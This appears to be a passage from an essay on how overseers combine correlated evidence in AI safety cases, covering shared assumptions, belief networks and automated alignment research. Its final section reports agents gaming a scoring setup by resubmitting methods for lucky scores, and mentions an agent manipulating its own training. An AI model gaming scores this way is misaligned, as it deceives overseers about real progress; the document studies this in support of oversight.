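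Dividing the assessment into subtasks doesn't remove the need for judgment, as the earlier example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to scheming showed. But suppose every subtask had a good answer. Each answer would still be a probability, and the errors behind these probabilities would be correlated. Bowkis and colleagues give three sources of this correlation:

- AI agents share weights, training data and the biases of the reward models that trained them.
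- Human reviewers share biases.
- Studies share assumptions, methods and concepts.

They conclude that existing oversight methods can't satisfactorily recombine correlated, probabilistic answers. Debate, for instance, was designed for arguments in which the subclaims logically imply the conclusion. Their conclusion is slightly too strong as a claim about every protocol, because prover-estimator debate does account for these correlations, at least for stable arguments.

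### Ten studies and one shared assumption

Suppose an AI system passes ten safety studies. A safe system would pass each one with probability 0.9 and an unsafe system with probability 0.3, so each pass is three times as likely if the system is safe. If the studies are independent, ten passes are 3^10 = 59,049 times as likely if the system is safe. A developer who started at even odds would put the chance that the system is unsafe at less than 0.002%.

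Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one assumption, such as a particular theory of how AI agents behave. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and in that case an unsafe system passes as often as a safe one. The ten passes then favour safety by only

0.9^10 / (0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10) ≈ 10 to 1

The chance that the system is unsafe is now about 9%, more than 5,000 times the earlier figure, although the assessment of each individual study has not changed. More studies of the same kind would hardly help, because the odds that the system is safe can never exceed 1/0.1, or 10 to 1.

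More agreement can even reduce confidence, as Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed in *Too good to be true* for archaeological evidence, legal evidence and tests for prime numbers. This happens in the safety example if a false assumption makes every system pass the studies, whether or not it is safe. Even a safe system should fail a study now and then, so a long run of passes suggests that the studies aren't working. The table shows how strongly an unbroken run of passes favours safety.

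| Studies passed | Independent studies | 10% chance that unsafe systems pass as often as safe ones | 10% chance that every system passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 6.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 10 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

In the last column, four passes are better evidence of safety than twenty. If the studies worked properly, a safe system would pass all twenty only about 12% of the time.

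### Making the assumption a separate subtask

The judgment can still be divided if someone has identified the shared assumption. Once we know whether it is true, the result of one study tells us nothing more about how reliable another is. So ten judges can each assess one study, an eleventh can assess the assumption, and a clerk can combine their answers. If the assumption has a probability q of being false, and unsafe systems then pass as often as safe ones, n passes favour safety by

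1 / (q + (1 − q)/3^n) to 1

The overseer can also use this formula to decide where to direct effort. Reducing the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 1% raises the odds after ten passes from 10:1 to about 100:1, which no number of extra studies based on the same assumption could do. The overseer could instead base five of the ten studies on a different assumption. If that assumption also has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the first, ten passes favour safety by 93:1.

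Engineers already combine different kinds of evidence for this reason, but different methods can share an assumption. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analysed an argument that a program was safe, based on both testing and a mathematical check of the code. In one plausible example, adding the mathematical check cut the remaining doubt to a third. However, the check compares the program with its specification, and a mistake in the specification could also affect how testers judge whether the program has passed. Littlewood and Wright found that adding a second line of evidence could lower confidence in the claim, even when that evidence was entirely favourable.

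If nobody has noticed the shared assumption, the overseer can't give it to a judge. The overseer could set aside some probability for unknown flaws, but that guess would determine the answer. Setting aside 5% limits the odds to 20 to 1, and 1% limits them to 100 to 1. The ten studies can't show which figure is right.

A more active approach is to look for the missing assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, suggest having a different team build a countercase, an argument that the system is not safe. This seems a good task for people or models with a different background from those who did the studies.

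Comparing studies two at a time can also miss dependence. Suppose an unsafe system passes each of three studies with probability 0.3 and any pair with probability 0.09, as if the studies were independent. An overseer who checked every pair for correlation would find none. But if passing two of the studies always means passing the third, the system passes all three with probability 0.09 instead of 0.027. If a safe system passes each study independently with probability 0.9, three passes favour safety by about 8 to 1, not 27 to 1. Ten studies have 45 pairs to check, but 968 groups of three or more.

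The pattern of dependence can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new agent that learns to manipulate its own training. Every study that assumed agents couldn't do this would become unreliable at once, even if those studies had seemed unrelated in reviews of earlier agents.

### Belief networks in safety cases

A Bayesian belief network is a diagram of known dependencies between uncertain facts. Each fact has a node with a table of probabilities, and arrows show which facts directly affect others. In the ten-study example, each study would have one arrow from the shared assumption and another from the system's safety.

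The arrows reduce the number of judgments needed. Describing every possible dependence among ten pass-or-fail results would take 1,023 probabilities for safe systems and another 1,023 for unsafe ones. The network needs 41, one for the assumption and four for each study (for a safe or unsafe system, with the assumption true or false).

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) applies a network to software testing. The specification affects both the program and the test oracle, which decides whether each test result is correct. In the paper's illustrative numbers, a correct program passes its tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one 33.1% of the time, so a pass favours correctness by only about 3 to 1. The paper then adds a separate assessment of how easy the specification is to test. If that assessment is favourable, a pass favours correctness by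 about 7.5 to 1. The improvement comes from examining something the other parts depend on, as the eleventh judge does in the ten-study example.

Overall confidence depends heavily on the rule used to recombine the subclaims. Suppose three subclaims have confidence levels of 90%, 85% and 80%. If all three must be true and nothing is known about how their errors are related, confidence in the conclusion is only guaranteed to be at least 55%. If any one of them is enough to establish the conclusion and their errors are independent, confidence is at least 99.7%. Three judges could therefore agree on every subclaim and still not know whether the overall case is strong.

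An AI safety case is often closer to the demanding end of this range. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a small part of a case that an AI cannot help with serious cyberattacks. They found that if that part's seven components all had to hold and were independent, 95% confidence in that part required 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubted that anyone could reach such confidence about uncertain future events.

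One of their claims was that the developer would withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. The developer would have to detect a new kind of attack, revise the safety case and take the system offline, and they estimated confidence in the three steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying these gives only 22% confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby later confirmed that multiplication is correct here because each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, though they no longer recommend it for safety cases in general.

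The time needed to build a network is probably not the main obstacle. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that one belief-network method takes about 14 hours for an argument with around 350 claims and pieces of evidence. But the estimate assumes an average of five minutes to judge each piece of evidence, and it counts only the links between a claim and its own supporting claims. It leaves out flaws that two pieces of evidence might share, and the 132 pieces in their example form 8,646 pairs.

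The harder problem is knowing what to put in the network. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that software can't derive the dependencies from the written argument, because the argument doesn't record them. In their 2020 paper, they also admitted that people can seldom give credible figures for all the probabilities a full analysis needs. Graydon and Holloway reviewed such methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, and knew of little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. A network is still useful for working out how a known assumption affects the conclusion, but it won't include assumptions that nobody has thought of.

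### Fewer studies and better forecasters

Another response is to reduce the number of studies someone has to combine. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an AI agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies that are as informative as possible. A second agent would see only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the condensed version would score higher the more accurate the predictions were. If an agent instead picked out the most important existing papers, the overseer would have to trust its choice.

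The ten-study example gives some support for condensing. With 10% doubt about the shared assumption, three passing studies favour safety by 7.5 to 1, and the other seven add little. If reviewers used the time they saved to reduce that doubt to 1%, the three studies would favour safety by about 21 to 1, twice as strongly as all ten did with 10% doubt.

But the proposed score only measures agreement with the original research, so it can't show whether that research was right. If the original studies all share a false assumption, condensed versions that share it can still predict their conclusions perfectly. Condensing helps only if people use the time it saves to question the research. It might make shared assumptions easier to notice, since reviewers could read a few studies closely instead of skimming hundreds.

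Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing whether AI agents can forecast correlated events. Suppose two neighbouring rivers each have a 20% chance of flooding this year. If the floods were independent, the chance of both would be 4%. If the same storms cause most floods in both rivers, the chance could be close to 20%. By comparing many such forecasts with what happened, researchers could learn which agents account for dependence well.

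Such tests would be an easy way to identify agents that routinely treat related events as independent. Good results would be harder to interpret, because an agent could be excellent at forecasting floods and still not notice that ten alignment studies depend on the same mistaken theory. Forecasters can learn from long river records that floods tend to happen together, but no comparable record exists of safety assessments for highly capable AI systems that later proved wrong. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same general concern about training agents on easier tasks and hoping that the skill carries over.

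### Failures that have their own tests

AI agents have done much better on alignment problems that researchers can measure separately. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten such problems in open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. These included deception, giving in to jailbreaks and sycophancy, which here means abandoning the truth to agree with a user.

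For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. It could read the other agents' results before trying again. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on each benchmark, measured as a share of the largest possible improvement. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53%, but a geometric mean of zero. Methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities were disqualified.

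For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the failures in nearly all the simulated conversations used to probe for bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

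This is a favourable case for dividing the work because each failure has its own test. An agent working on sycophancy can find out in about an hour whether a method helped, without knowing about the work on jailbreaks. If its theory of sycophancy is wrong, the score will probably show it. The rule for combining benchmark scores was also fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, where flawed human judgment decides whether the work succeeded. Even in this favourable case, Chen and colleagues needed varied measurements, because methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

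The failures are not completely separate, since training that reduces one can make another worse. So in a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to reduce all ten at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. But the same audit was used to guide the training and to judge the result, so the score doesn't reflect any problems the audit missed.

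They also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting a method to get a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 was the model behind the agents, and it also made the final decision about whether each suspicious attempt was cheating. Using the same model in both roles is the first source of correlation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, so the true number could be higher than 39.

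A developer could use agents like these to fix many known problems before a release, which would make the system safer. The developer would still have to decide what the improved scores imply about the system as a whole. Ten good results from similar audits, produced and checked by similar models, are correlated evidence. They are also weak evidence about failures that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues list such failures among the main ways automated alignment work could go wrong.
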